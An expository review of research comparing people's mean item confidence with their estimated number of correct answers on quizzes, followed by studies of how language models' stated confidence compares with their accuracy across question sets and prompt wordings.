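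After the test, students also estimated what share of their "100% confident" answers had been right. Sixty-seven of them gave a figure below 100%, and the researchers pointed out that this meant they hadn't followed the instruction. Most replied that they had been certain of each answer, but knew that some such answers would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which ones to change. This is understandable but still incoherent, because someone who expects 93 of 100 answers to be right, and can't tell them apart, should give each of them 93%. When the researchers asked how they had chosen their confidence, most students mentioned cues, such as a city being in the industrial Ruhr region, where most cities are large. Nothing in the interviews suggested that they had also used their expected score.

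The scale was another possible cause. As in the trivia study by Cash and colleagues, confidence couldn't go below 50% but the count could, so people's mean confidence would come out too high if they wanted to say "30%" and couldn't. To test this, 47 of the students received a scale from 0% to 100%, with the advice to use a number below 50% if they came to think they should have picked the other option. Such ratings made up only 1.1% of their answers, and about half of these came from one student, who used them 67 times. Overestimation on the selected set was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale, and on the representative set it was 3.7 and 1.8. The counts were essentially the same with either scale, so the restricted scale wasn't the cause, at least for these students.

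### Fifty questions or two

The researchers also considered whether people might have a single feeling of how well they are doing and translate it differently into a percentage and a count. If so, the gap should be the same however many questions the count covers. The theory implies instead that the gap should shrink for short series, because people can still remember how confident they were in the last few answers and use that as an additional cue.

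To test this, they had different groups estimate their number of correct answers after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 questions. From 50 questions to 2, the gap between mean confidence and these estimates fell from 18.9 to 6.9 points on the selected set and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the representative set. Neither confidence nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so the gap shrank because the estimates rose toward the mean confidence.

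This fits the idea of remembered confidences. A student who has just written "70%" and "90%" can hardly avoid thinking of those numbers when estimating how many of the two answers are right, whereas few people could recall 50 ratings. But a series of two also limits the possible replies to 0, 1 and 2. Someone who is 75% confident in each of two independent answers has a 56% chance of having both right, so a person who reports the most likely count will say 2, or 100%. Such replies would raise the counts even if people had forgotten their ratings. They would also make the way people turn a feeling into a number depend on the length of the series, which weakens the case against the rival explanation. Xu and colleagues gave language models sets of five and ten questions, which are between these two lengths. This problem is smaller there, but recent ratings are still easy to recall or reread.

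The estimates that students made for each level of confidence also suggest that it matters what people have in front of them. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers gave everyone an enlarged copy of the confidence scale and asked what percentage of the answers in each category had been right:

| Confidence category (%) | Estimated correct (%) | Actually correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.0 | 88.8 |
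| 91–99 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| 81–90 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| 71–80 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| 61–70 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| 51–60 | 53.7 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 49.8 | 56.3 |

The students expected to be right less often than their confidence implied, which Gigerenzer and colleagues took as evidence that people distinguish being 85% confident from being right 85% of the time. They had also predicted that overestimation would disappear here, and it did in all but the top two categories.

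Weighted by how often the students used each category, these estimates average 64.8%, against a true 69.1%. The same students' block-by-block counts average about 53%, which is 12 points lower, though both are frequency estimates for the same 350 answers. Failure to remember how often they used each category can't account for the difference. The students expected to be right 49.8% of the time even on pure guesses, so an overall figure of 53% would make sense only if nearly every answer had been close to a guess, and they had used the 50% category for just 29% of their answers. The paper acknowledges that the underestimation was weaker here than might have been expected. Asking for a frequency was not enough to produce the very low numbers, which appeared when students estimated a score for a long block of questions without the confidence scale as a guide.

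### Lower on both sets, more accurate on one

In both experiments, the students' count was lower than their mean confidence on both sets of questions, but it was the better forecast only on the selected set. On the representative set, which consisted of random pairs of German cities, the count was off by 18.5 points in the first experiment and 11.0 in the second, while the mean confidence was off by 0.9 and 4.7.

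Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves reject the view that frequency judgments are better calibrated in general. They note that counts can be wrong for the same reason as confidences, when the questions aren't typical of the cases a person has in mind. Retellings tend to leave out this half of the result. In his own chapter from the same year, Gigerenzer tabulates only the selected set and writes that the "cognitive illusion" disappeared once people estimated frequencies. He mentions that the theory also predicts underestimation, but doesn't give the figures from the city questions.

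The counts' accuracy on the selected set is also less impressive than it looks. In the first experiment, the students' true score was almost 19 points higher on the representative questions than on the selected ones, but their average count was less than 3 points higher. On both sets they estimated that they had got slightly more than half right, about what they would have scored by guessing. An estimate like that will be accurate on any test where people do little better than chance. In the second experiment the counts rose more, by 11.5 points, while accuracy rose by 17.7. Mean confidence rose by only 4.1 points in the first experiment and 8.2 in the second, so neither forecast rose as much as accuracy in either experiment.

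The theory is consistent with the flat counts, because students who judged by their usual quiz scores had no reason to expect a higher score on the cities. But people would also give low, nearly constant estimates if they left out their lucky guesses, as in the stricter kind of counting described in the previous section, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

The selected questions were also much harder than the representative ones. Overconfidence generally grows with difficulty, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, so difficulty alone might explain why mean confidence was too high on the selected questions and about right on the representative ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to show that subject matter made no difference by picking 50 city questions that had been as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions. They found the same overconfidence.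 But picking questions because many people got them wrong lowers accuracy while leaving confidence nearly as high, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty.

Hoffrage (2011), one of the original authors, acknowledged the problem in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic ...* and reported two attempts to solve it, both about confidence in single answers. The first compared random pairs of German cities with random pairs of American cities, which the researchers expected German students to find much harder. The students got 75.7% of the German pairs and 76.0% of the American pairs right, so there was no difference in difficulty to study. The second attempt used random pairs of famous people and asked 100 students in Salzburg which person had lived longer, a hard question, and which had been born earlier, an easier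 one. They got 57.1% of the harder questions right with a mean confidence of 62.3%, and 73.5% of the easier ones right with a mean confidence of 76.8%. They therefore overestimated their accuracy by 5.2 points on the harder questions and 3.3 points on the easier ones.

Accuracy on the hard questions about famous people was nearly the same as on the selected set in the second experiment, where the students' mean confidence was about 15 points too high. Random sampling therefore seems to have removed most of the overconfidence expected from difficulty alone. However, the topics and the students were different, and critics later found larger overestimation on other random sets.

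## Later experiments on people and competing explanations

After the 1991 experiments, critics doubted that drawing questions at random had made the students' confidence accurate, and psychologists proposed several other reasons why people's counts are so low. The dispute about random questions helps to show which forecast is wrong when there is a gap between them. If mean confidence is about right on random questions, a count 15 points below it must be too low.

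### Random questions and hard questions

Brenner and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the questions mattered more than how researchers had chosen them. They cited an experiment by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which ranked higher on some attribute. On population, people got 68% right with a mean confidence of 75%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by more on voting rates and education levels, where they did no better than guessing.

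Brenner and colleagues also pointed to about 25 sets of results, all from random questions, that Peter Juslin and two other Swedish psychologists had collected. Mean confidence was about right overall, but it averaged 7 points too high in the five sets where people got 65% or less right, and 5 points too low in the four sets where they got more than 78% right.

Their more basic objection was that it's often unclear what set of questions a random question is drawn from. There is a list of all the German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but not of all the questions in politics or baseball. They thought it more promising to study predictions of real events, such as a physician's prediction that a patient has pneumonia.

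*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a research report that includes a draft of Tversky's paper with Griffin, describes a test of this kind. The researchers asked 111 students about twelve events in the following two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco Forty-Niners would win or tie their next two games. The students' mean confidence was 77% and their accuracy was 62%. But the researchers still chose the twelve events, and every student judged the same ones. If all the students had backed the same outcomes, luck alone would have given the accuracy figure a standard error of about 14 points.

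Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, replied with a review of 130 separate samples of participants who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. Of these samples, 95 answered selected sets of questions and 35 answered representative sets. Mean confidence was 73% on both kinds of set, which was 9 points above accuracy on the selected sets (64%) and 1 point above accuracy on the representative sets (72%).

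To control for difficulty, they compared the harder representative sets with selected sets of the same accuracy. At 65% accuracy, people overestimated by 10 points on 29 selected sets and by 5 points on 12 representative ones. Brenner and colleagues had written that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. This comparison provides some, but it doesn't fully support either side, because people were still overconfident on hard, randomly sampled questions.

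Juslin and colleagues thought that much of the remaining link between difficulty and overconfidence was a statistical artifact. Suppose four groups of people all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, two groups score 80% and the other two score 70%. The groups that scored 70% look overconfident by 5 points and the others look underconfident by 5, although nobody's judgment is biased. The confidence scale adds a second artifact. A person who is right half the time can't be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%, so if they use the scale carelessly, they will look overconfident.

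They corrected 17 of their own representative samples for both artifacts. Before the corrections, overestimation rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, which was not significantly different from zero, but the margin of error was 2.7 points in either direction, so an effect of 4 points would also fit the data. They advise caution because each correction depends on its own assumptions.

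The choice of questions also affects whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, analyzed 16 experiments with two-option questions. On questions that most people answered correctly, people were more confident when they were right. The reverse was true on questions that most people got wrong. A test-writer who picks many such questions will therefore lower people's AUROC as well as their accuracy. A random sample contains fewer of them, which is why people usually seem good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

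People's mean confidence is roughly accurate on randomly selected questions of moderate difficulty and too high on hard or tricky ones. Juslin and colleagues didn't ask anyone to estimate their number of correct answers, so their review can't explain why those estimates are lower than mean confidence.

### One person, or everyone like them

Gigerenzer had suggested that overconfidence disappears when people judge frequencies. Brenner and colleagues tested this by asking a single-event question and a frequency question that relied on the same information.

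First, 206 Stanford students rated their own personalities on three scales, such as extrovert to introvert, and answered 78 two-option questions about themselves, such as whether they enjoyed gambling or whether they would rather be an accountant or a social worker. Another 39 students received a personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and tried to predict the answers. Half of them predicted the answers of one person, chosen at random from everyone with that profile, and gave their confidence in each prediction. The other half predicted which answer most people with the profile had chosen, and estimated what percentage had chosen it.

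A coherent judge would give the same number whether asked how common something is in a group or how likely it is for a random member of that group. If 60% of people with a given profile enjoy gambling, the chance that a randomly chosen one does is also 60%.

The two groups gave nearly the same numbers. Their answers differed significantly on 8 of the 78 questions for one profile and on 10 for the other, when chance would have produced about 8. Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. The group that estimated percentages gave an average estimate of 72% for one profile, when the true average was 56%, and its estimates were too high on 87% of the questions. The difference between confidence (76.9%) and accuracy (56.7%) was larger in a repeat in Tel Aviv with 86 students, who could win \$20 for being among the five most accurate.

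This is good evidence against the claim that asking for a frequency cures overconfidence. The people who estimated percentages were judging frequencies and were still far too extreme. They also ignored useful background information, and would have done better to disregard the profile and think about students in general. Brenner and colleagues asked other students, who saw no profile, how Stanford students in general would answer. Those estimates correlated with the true answers at 0.61 for one profile and 0.75 for the other, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for the predictions based on a profile.

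It is more doubtful that the experiment applies to people's estimates of their own scores, because nobody in it had to estimate how many of their 78 predictions were right. The frequency group made a separate judgment about other people for each question, whereas a count is a single judgment about oneself. Both groups also answered on a scale from 50% to 100%, so nobody could give the below-chance figures that often appear in counts.

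Gigerenzer's theory is also consistent with the result. According to the theory, the gap arises because people use two different reference classes. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment, both groups saw the same profile and presumably thought of the same kind of people, so the theory does not predict a gap.

Brenner and colleagues similarly concluded that the usual gap between answers to frequency and probability questions must come from a difference in evidence and not from the response scale. They reasoned that the gap would otherwise remain when the evidence is the same. They seem right about the response scale, since the word "percentage" clearly isn't enough to lower people's estimates. But the experiment didn't rule out every explanation other than evidence. A count also differs from item confidences in covering a whole set at once, and people might be bad at adding up their confidences.

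### Evidence about an answer and evidence about a test

Griffin and Tversky argue that people's confidence in individual predictions needn't match their estimate of how many will be right, because the two judgments rely on different evidence. In their example, a sportscaster compares the two teams when asked about one game. When asked how many of the season's predictions will be right, the same person thinks about how hard games are to predict and how well earlier predictions turned out.

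They also proposed that confidence in a single case goes wrong because people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how clearly it points one way, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Because of this bias, people are overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful.

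Their evidence for underconfidence came from people predicting their own behavior, about which they know a lot. Tversky reports that 60 students estimated how they would answer a poll on social and political questions later in the term. They were right 87% of the time with a mean confidence of 81%. The researchers also discreetly asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. The colleagues gave their preferred offer a 66% chance on average, and 23 of them took it. (Tversky admits that they may just have been reluctant to sound too sure.)

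Kahneman and Tversky described the same contrast as one between an inside view, in which a person thinks about the details of the case, and an outside view, in which the person considers how similar cases turned out. They thought that people favor the inside view even when they know the relevant statistics. For example, students and professors underestimate how long their academic projects will take, although they generally know that they tend to be too optimistic.

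People can therefore stay confident in each answer while knowing that their overall record is worse than that confidence implies. Tversky compares this to a person who holds many beliefs but also believes that some of them are false. That sounds reasonable for beliefs without probabilities, since nobody can say which ones to give up. It is harder to excuse when each belief has a probability, because the person can lower all of the probabilities, as the 1991 students could have done with their "100% confident" answers.

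Kahneman and Tversky said they could see no difference between Gigerenzer's account of how people arrive at the two numbers and their own. They disagreed with him about whether the mismatch is an error, and about whether people rely only on frequencies they have learned. Kahneman and Tversky thought that similarity and ideas about causes also matter.

Researchers could test this explanation by changing what people know about their past results. If people are told that they did badly on a similar test, the number of questions they expect to get right should fall much more than their confidence in each answer. Under this explanation, the gap could also reverse. A person with an excellent record who meets ten unfamiliar questions might feel 60% sure of each answer and still expect to get eight right, because they usually do well. Forgetting lucky guesses can't explain this reversal, since it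 can only lower the number people expect to get right.

Fleisig and Zakay (2014), in *The confidence-frequency effect*, reject as too vague and general a similar explanation that they attribute to Schneider (1995) and to Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990). Their criticism is fair, because knowing that people use different evidence for the two answers isn't enough to predict which answer will be lower. That also requires measuring what people believe about the test and their past scores.

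### Lucky guesses

A more specific explanation is that people leave their lucky guesses out of the count. Suppose a person answers ten two-option questions, knows four of the answers and guesses the other six. The person should give 100% to each of the four and 50% to each of the six. The expected score is

$$4 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 7,$$

so the mean item confidence is 70%. But when somebody asks how many answers were right, the person thinks of the four they knew and says something close to 4. The count is then 40% and the gap is 30 points, although every single confidence was reasonable.

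According to Fleisig and Zakay, Griffin and Tversky found that some participants counted only the answers they knew for certain. Varda Liberman, one of Brenner's co-authors, made this the main explanation in 2004. She argued that people don't realize a guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right.

Fleisig and Zakay describe her experiment. Everyone answered two-option questions, gave a confidence for each answer and then estimated what percentage they had got right. Only one group learned that their estimate should be 50% or higher, because random answers would be right about half the time. People's estimates were lower than their mean confidence without this guidance and higher with it.

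A single sentence reversed the gap, which supports Liberman's explanation but is a larger effect than it predicts. If people had only started to count their lucky guesses, their estimates should have risen only to about their mean confidence. But the sentence both reminded people about chance and ruled out any answer below 50%. People who would have said 35% had to pick a higher number, and those who already counted their guesses may have taken the instruction as a hint to go higher. A group given the reminder without the lower limit would have shown the effect of the reminder alone.

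The 1991 data partly support Liberman's proposal that people leave lucky guesses out of their counts because they misunderstand the odds. The students in the first experiment marked 29% of their answers as pure guesses. If they had left out every lucky guess, their counts would have been about 14.5 points too low, which is most of the 17-point gap. But the same students expected about half of their pure guesses to be right, so they evidently understood the odds. If they left out lucky guesses, it was because they didn't think of them while counting.

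The number of options gives a cleaner test. With $m$ options, a blind guess is right with probability $1/m$. A person who guesses on a share $g$ of the questions and leaves out all the lucky ones will therefore have a gap of $g/m$. For the person who knows four answers and guesses six:

| Type of question | Expected lucky guesses | Expected score | Count that omits guesses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
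| Two options | 3 | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| Four options | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Open-ended | about 0 | about 4 | 4 | about 0 |

On an open-ended question, such as "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", a person with no idea has almost no chance of guessing right, so there are few lucky guesses to forget and the gap should be much smaller. It might not vanish, because people also have hunches. If the six uncertain answers were hunches, each with a 30% chance of being right, a person who counted only the answers they knew would leave out an expected 1.8 right answers, for a gap of 18 points.

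Griffin and Tversky's explanation gives no reason to expect the gap to shrink in this way, since people can think about an earlier open-ended quiz as easily as an earlier multiple-choice one. Testing the same facts in both formats could help decide between the explanations, but the quiz experiments described here used only two-option questions. The closest available evidence is a study by Stone and colleagues (2011), which Fleisig and Zakay cite as finding the gap in tests of physical skill, where there are no answer options and no built-in 50% chance of success. If the gap appears there too, forgotten guesses on two-option questions can't be the whole explanation, although people might also leave lucky throws out of their estimates.

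The limits of the scale could produce a similar pattern. Fleisig and Zakay report that Keren (1991) attributed the gap to the different lower limits of the two scales. When he removed the counts below chance, the two forecasts no longer differed. But removing the lowest counts raises the average, whatever made those counts low. Sniezek and colleagues didn't replicate his result, and the 1991 researchers had found that letting confidence run from 0% to 100% made little difference.

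### Counting from remembered confidences

Fleisig and Zakay proposed that people do use their confidence in each answer when they estimate a score, but take a shortcut in which they count the answers they were sure of, add about half of those they guessed, and ignore the rest. In the researchers' example, a person is 100% confident in three answers, 70% in three and 50% in four. The person estimates a score of 5 out of 10, from the three sure answers and half of the four guesses. Adding up all ten confidences gives 7.1, which is 21 percentage points higher.

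Liberman's explanation gives almost the same answer in this example. A person who left out the four guesses but valued the other six answers correctly would expect 5.1 right. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need sets with a different mix of confidences:

| Confidence in ten answers | Sum of confidences | Count without guesses | Sure answers plus half the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
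| Four at 100%, six at 50% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Three at 100%, three at 70%, four at 50% | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Ten at 70% | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If people forget lucky guesses, the gap should be largest when every answer is either certain or a guess. If they use the shortcut, there should be no gap in that case, and the gap should be largest when most answers fall between those extremes. The last row also shows that the shortcut is incomplete. Hardly anyone who was 70% sure of each of ten answers would say that none was right, so people must do something else when they have no sure answers to count.

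In their experiment, 40 students answered 40 two-option questions on topics from Israeli high schools, with no trick questions. The students gave a confidence from 50 to 100 for each answer, estimated how many they had got right and wrote down how they arrived at that number. Finally, they tried to recall how often they had used each confidence level.

Participants answered 70.9% of the questions correctly. Their mean confidence was 76.9%, about 6 points too high, while their estimates of the number correct averaged 57.3%, nearly 14 points too low. These estimates were clearly less accurate than mean confidence, and the two differed by almost 20 points.

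The students remembered their confidences well. They recalled how many answers they had given in each of seven confidence ranges, and the average calculated from these figures was 77.5%, almost the same as the true mean. Their memory was best at the two ends of the scale. The correlation between the recalled and actual number of answers was 0.76 for answers at 100% and 0.68 for those at 50%, but only 0.14 for answers in the 70s. This fits the idea that people build their count mostly from sure answers and guesses. Forgetting can't explain the gap here, because the students estimated 57% even though they remembered enough to estimate 77%.

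Their written explanations give some idea of what they did instead. Fifteen explanations mentioned counting the answers marked 100%, and fourteen mentioned counting the guesses and reducing that number, for example by half. Many of these students evidently remembered that guesses can be right, which also counts against Liberman's explanation.

People may not know how they arrive at an estimate, though, and the students wrote their explanations only after giving the number. The researchers could also have run a more direct test by using each student's confidences to work out what the shortcut would give, then comparing that with the student's actual reply. They had the data to do this but reported averages and correlations instead.

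According to their explanations, 29 students based their estimate of how many questions they got right on their confidence in the answers. The other 11 mentioned things like their general ability or just a feeling.

| How students said they estimated | Correct (%) | Mean item confidence (%) | Count (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From confidence in the answers (29) | 71.3 | 76.0 | 52.9 | 23 |
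| Some other way (11) | 70.0 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 11 |

The students who went back over their answers gave estimates about 18 points too low, while the estimates of those who went by a general impression were less than 2 points too low. Fleisig and Zakay describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Griffin and Buehler (1999), which used 20 two-option questions. In that experiment, the gap was largest among people who counted only the answers they had marked 100%, smaller among those who counted the answers they were fairly confident in and added some for guesses, and smallest among those who relied on the difficulty of the test, their general knowledge or their experience of similar tests.

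The people who said they used background evidence for the count had the smallest gaps, which counts against the view that using such evidence causes the gap. The largest gaps occurred among people who said they used the same confidences that make up the mean, and who combined them badly. The comparison isn't decisive, because the students chose their own methods and only eleven of Fleisig and Zakay's students were in the more accurate group. Background evidence might also have suggested a fairly high score on this test because it covered school topics and had no trick questions. On a trickier test, the same students might have overestimated. Still, the comparison suggests that at least some of the gap comes from faulty addition.

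The explanations are compatible, and different people probably do different things. In simple visual tasks, too, people's confidence in their overall performance seems to depend partly on how confident they were in each trial and partly on whether they received feedback.

### How stable the gap is

In ordinary two-option quizzes, people's estimate of their number of correct answers, as a percentage, is usually lower than their mean confidence, often by 15 to 20 points. Fleisig and Zakay cite a typical gap of about 15 points from a 2004 review by Hoffrage. The gaps in May's study and in the 1991 experiments, for blocks of 50 questions, were slightly larger. Other researchers have found the same effect and call it the "aggregation effect", a name from Treadwell and Nelson (1996).

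But the size of the gap depends a lot on the experiment's design. In 1991 it shrank by more than half when students estimated their score after every two questions. In Fleisig and Zakay's experiment it was 11 or 23 points, depending on how students said they had arrived at the count. Liberman reversed it with one sentence of instructions. A gap that varies this much is unlikely to reflect a fixed difference between how people think about probabilities and how they think about frequencies.

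The gap between estimated counts and mean confidence also varies between people. In Fleisig and Zakay's experiment, the students' counts averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 19.7 points, compared with standard deviations of 7.0 for mean confidence and 11.0 for the true scores. Subtracting 20 points from a student's mean confidence would therefore predict that student's count poorly.

The gap between people's estimated number of correct answers and their mean confidence is more predictable than the error in either forecast. Moore and Healy found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Someone who underestimates their score on a moderately easy quiz may therefore overestimate it on a very hard one. Mean confidence follows the same pattern, so both forecasts can go from too low to too high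 while the gap between them stays about the same.

The true score lay between the two forecasts in May's study, in Fleisig and Zakay's, and in three of the four comparisons from 1991, but neither forecast was consistently closer to it.

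## How average confidence compares with accuracy in language models

Language models' average confidence, like people's, tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The most detailed evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, they report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. This 9-point difference makes mean confidence look more accurate than it usually is. Asking a model how many questions it will get right is useful only if its answer is closer to the true score than its mean confidence is.

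### Too high on some sets, too low on others

Four of the six sets are ordinary tests. BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia, SciQ contains science questions, SAT-EN contains reading comprehension questions from an American college entrance exam, and LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. In LifeEval, which the researchers created, a model guesses the age at which someone will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. In HaluEval, the models only rated answers that the researchers supplied, so the accuracy figure is for those answers.

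On every set except HaluEval, the models reasoned briefly, answered and stated their confidence in a single reply. For the three multiple-choice sets, they gave a probability for each option, and the highest was used as the item confidence. The table shows averages over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Mean item confidence (%) | Overestimation (points) | Lowest and highest model (points) |
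|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 | −15 to +55 |
| HaluEval | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 | +2 to +44 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 | −3 to +17 |
| LifeEval | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 | −4 to +27 |
| SciQ | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 | −15 to +3 |
| SAT-EN | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 | −22 to +2 |

Confidence is higher than accuracy on some question sets and lower on others, so the differences partly cancel in an overall average. If each set counts equally, mean confidence is 80% and mean accuracy is 73%, a difference of 7 percentage points, but the average absolute difference is 13 points. Both means are lower than the paper's overall figures. Weighting the sets by their number of questions gives 81% and 72%, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

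Even the average for a single set can be misleading. On LSAT-AR, the eleven models overestimated their accuracy by an average of 25 points. But four of them got more than 95% of the puzzles right, and their mean confidence was about 2 points too low. The other seven got 37% right on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. The set contained only 86 questions after the researchers dropped those that some models hadn't answered in a usable form, but luck can't explain the 41-point gap between these seven models' confidence and accuracy.

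Confidence varies much less than accuracy. Across the four ordinary tests, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%, while average confidence ranged only from 82% to 92%. LifeEval shows the same pattern when only the difficulty of the question changes. The models' average confidence rose from 34.2% when the guess had to be within 1 year of the truth to 80.5% when it had to be within 20 years, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables, so luck in the scores can't explain this pattern, though it may explain some of the hard-easy effect in people.

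On LifeEval, the five models built to reason at length had a mean confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of memorized life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies showed almost no such signs, and its mean confidence was still within 1.4 points of its accuracy. On SAT-EN, all five reasoning models were underconfident, o3 by 22 points.

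Across 55 combinations of a model and a question set, excluding HaluEval, mean confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 13 points. To be more accurate than mean confidence on tests like these, a direct estimate needs an average error below roughly 13 points.

### How the wording changes the average

Average confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The researchers presented each option in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that option. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the option appeared as the model's own reply, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method of asking. When it appeared in the user's message, the total was between 135% and 243%.

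The average confidence per option was therefore 50–79% in the first case and 34–61% in the second, when it should have been 25%. Mean item confidence includes only the confidence in the chosen option, so its error can't be calculated from these totals. But because the totals exceed 100%, the mean depends on whether the researcher rescales them. Suppose a model gives the four options 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 200%. The chosen answer counts as 90% if the researcher uses the stated number, but as 45% if the researcher scales the four to add up to 100%. If every question went this way, the forecast would be either 90% or 45%.

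Scaling doesn't necessarily give a better forecast. The six models chose the right option on 58% to 83% of the questions, so the 45% forecast in this invented case would be too low for all of them. Michael and colleagues told their models to make the probabilities add up to 1, which may have contributed to the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same kind of prompt for LSAT-AR, where most models were far too confident.

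Presenting an answer as the model's own raised its stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average. The increase was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 11 points for GPT-5.2 and 35 points for Qwen3 30B, with the first and last marking the ends of the range. This framing may also have raised the HaluEval figures, because Michael and colleagues' prompt told the models that they had written the supplied answers.

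*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Lowering confidence this way was almost certain to improve calibration on the four-option test, because three quarters of the options were wrong and the models were too confident in them. A forecast of the model's score uses only its confidence in the answers it chose. Most of those were right, so the same change could make average confidence too low. Calibration also improved on mathematics and general-knowledge questions without listed options, which is better evidence for the method.

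Asking for confidence in a separate prompt can make the average too low. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash answered 90.9% of 99 trivia questions correctly. The confidence it stated along with its answers had an expected calibration error of 2.9 points, so its mean confidence was within 2.9 points of its accuracy. When the model was asked about the same answers in a second prompt, its mean confidence was 77.6%, or 13 points too low. Rewording the second prompt changed the ratings from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 by 4 to 8 points on average. DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so these results are only a rough illustration of the problem.

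### Confidence in the parts of an answer

Researchers can also ask a model about the parts of its answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A program created the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. After answering, each model gave separate probabilities that its answer, its facts and its reasoning were correct. The researchers multiplied the last two to get a second measure of confidence in the answer.

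| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Overestimation, stated (points) | Overestimation, facts × reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 94 | 59 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 94 | 30 | 24 |
| o1 | 73 | 95 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 86 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 94 | 33 | 24 |

The calculated confidence was 5 to 9 points lower than the stated confidence, but still far too high. The reduction is mostly arithmetic, because multiplying two probabilities below 100% gives a number smaller than either. Sun and colleagues see the difference as evidence of a conjunction fallacy, in which someone rates a combination of things as more likely than its parts allow. But a yes-or-no answer can be right even when the facts or the reasoning are wrong. If a model is 95% sure of each and the two are independent, it should be about 90% sure that both are right. If luck would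 make its answer right in half of the other cases, it should be about 95% confident in the answer. The stated confidences could therefore be coherent, although they were inaccurate.

Mean confidence can also be nearly useless for comparing models. In the table, GPT-3.5 and o1 differ by 38 points in accuracy but by only 1 point in confidence. Some of the overestimation may reflect unclear questions. On 2,000 questions that the researchers checked by hand, overestimation fell from 22 to 15 points for o1 and from 30 to 26 for GPT-4o, though these questions may also have been easier. People who answered questions from this set got 66% right, with a mean confidence of 70%.

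### Confidence before and after answering

Models usually state their confidence after answering, so overconfidence might come from having just committed to an answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six models rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to answer each question correctly, without answering it. In a second version, the models answered first and then rated their answer on the same scale. This comparison is useful because it changes whether the model answers before rating but keeps one rating per question.

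The models were overconfident whether or not they had written an answer first, both on open-ended trivia from TriviaQA and on MMLU. But the paper reports only calibration error, so it doesn't show whether answering first raises or lowers mean confidence.

Answering first had mixed effects on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, three of the six models improved and three got worse. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.78 for Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.74 to 0.59 for Gemma 2 9B. On MMLU, five of the six improved, but the highest AUROC was only 0.63.

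A model that rates its confidence after answering can use the answer as evidence. If it has just written an obscure name, for example, it may have more reason for doubt. But the study of four-option questions found that presenting an answer as the model's own raises confidence, so the two effects could cancel out. A researcher could separate them by adding a third version that presents the model's answer as the user's. Liu and colleagues' wording also changed slightly, from confidence in the model's ability to confidence in the answer.

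### Ratings of effort and ability

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required and their ability to do it. The researchers treated low effort ratings as predictions of success. Effort and ability ratings were usually better than confidence ratings at separating correct from incorrect responses. The best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average, though some of this advantage comes from picking the best rating after seeing the results.

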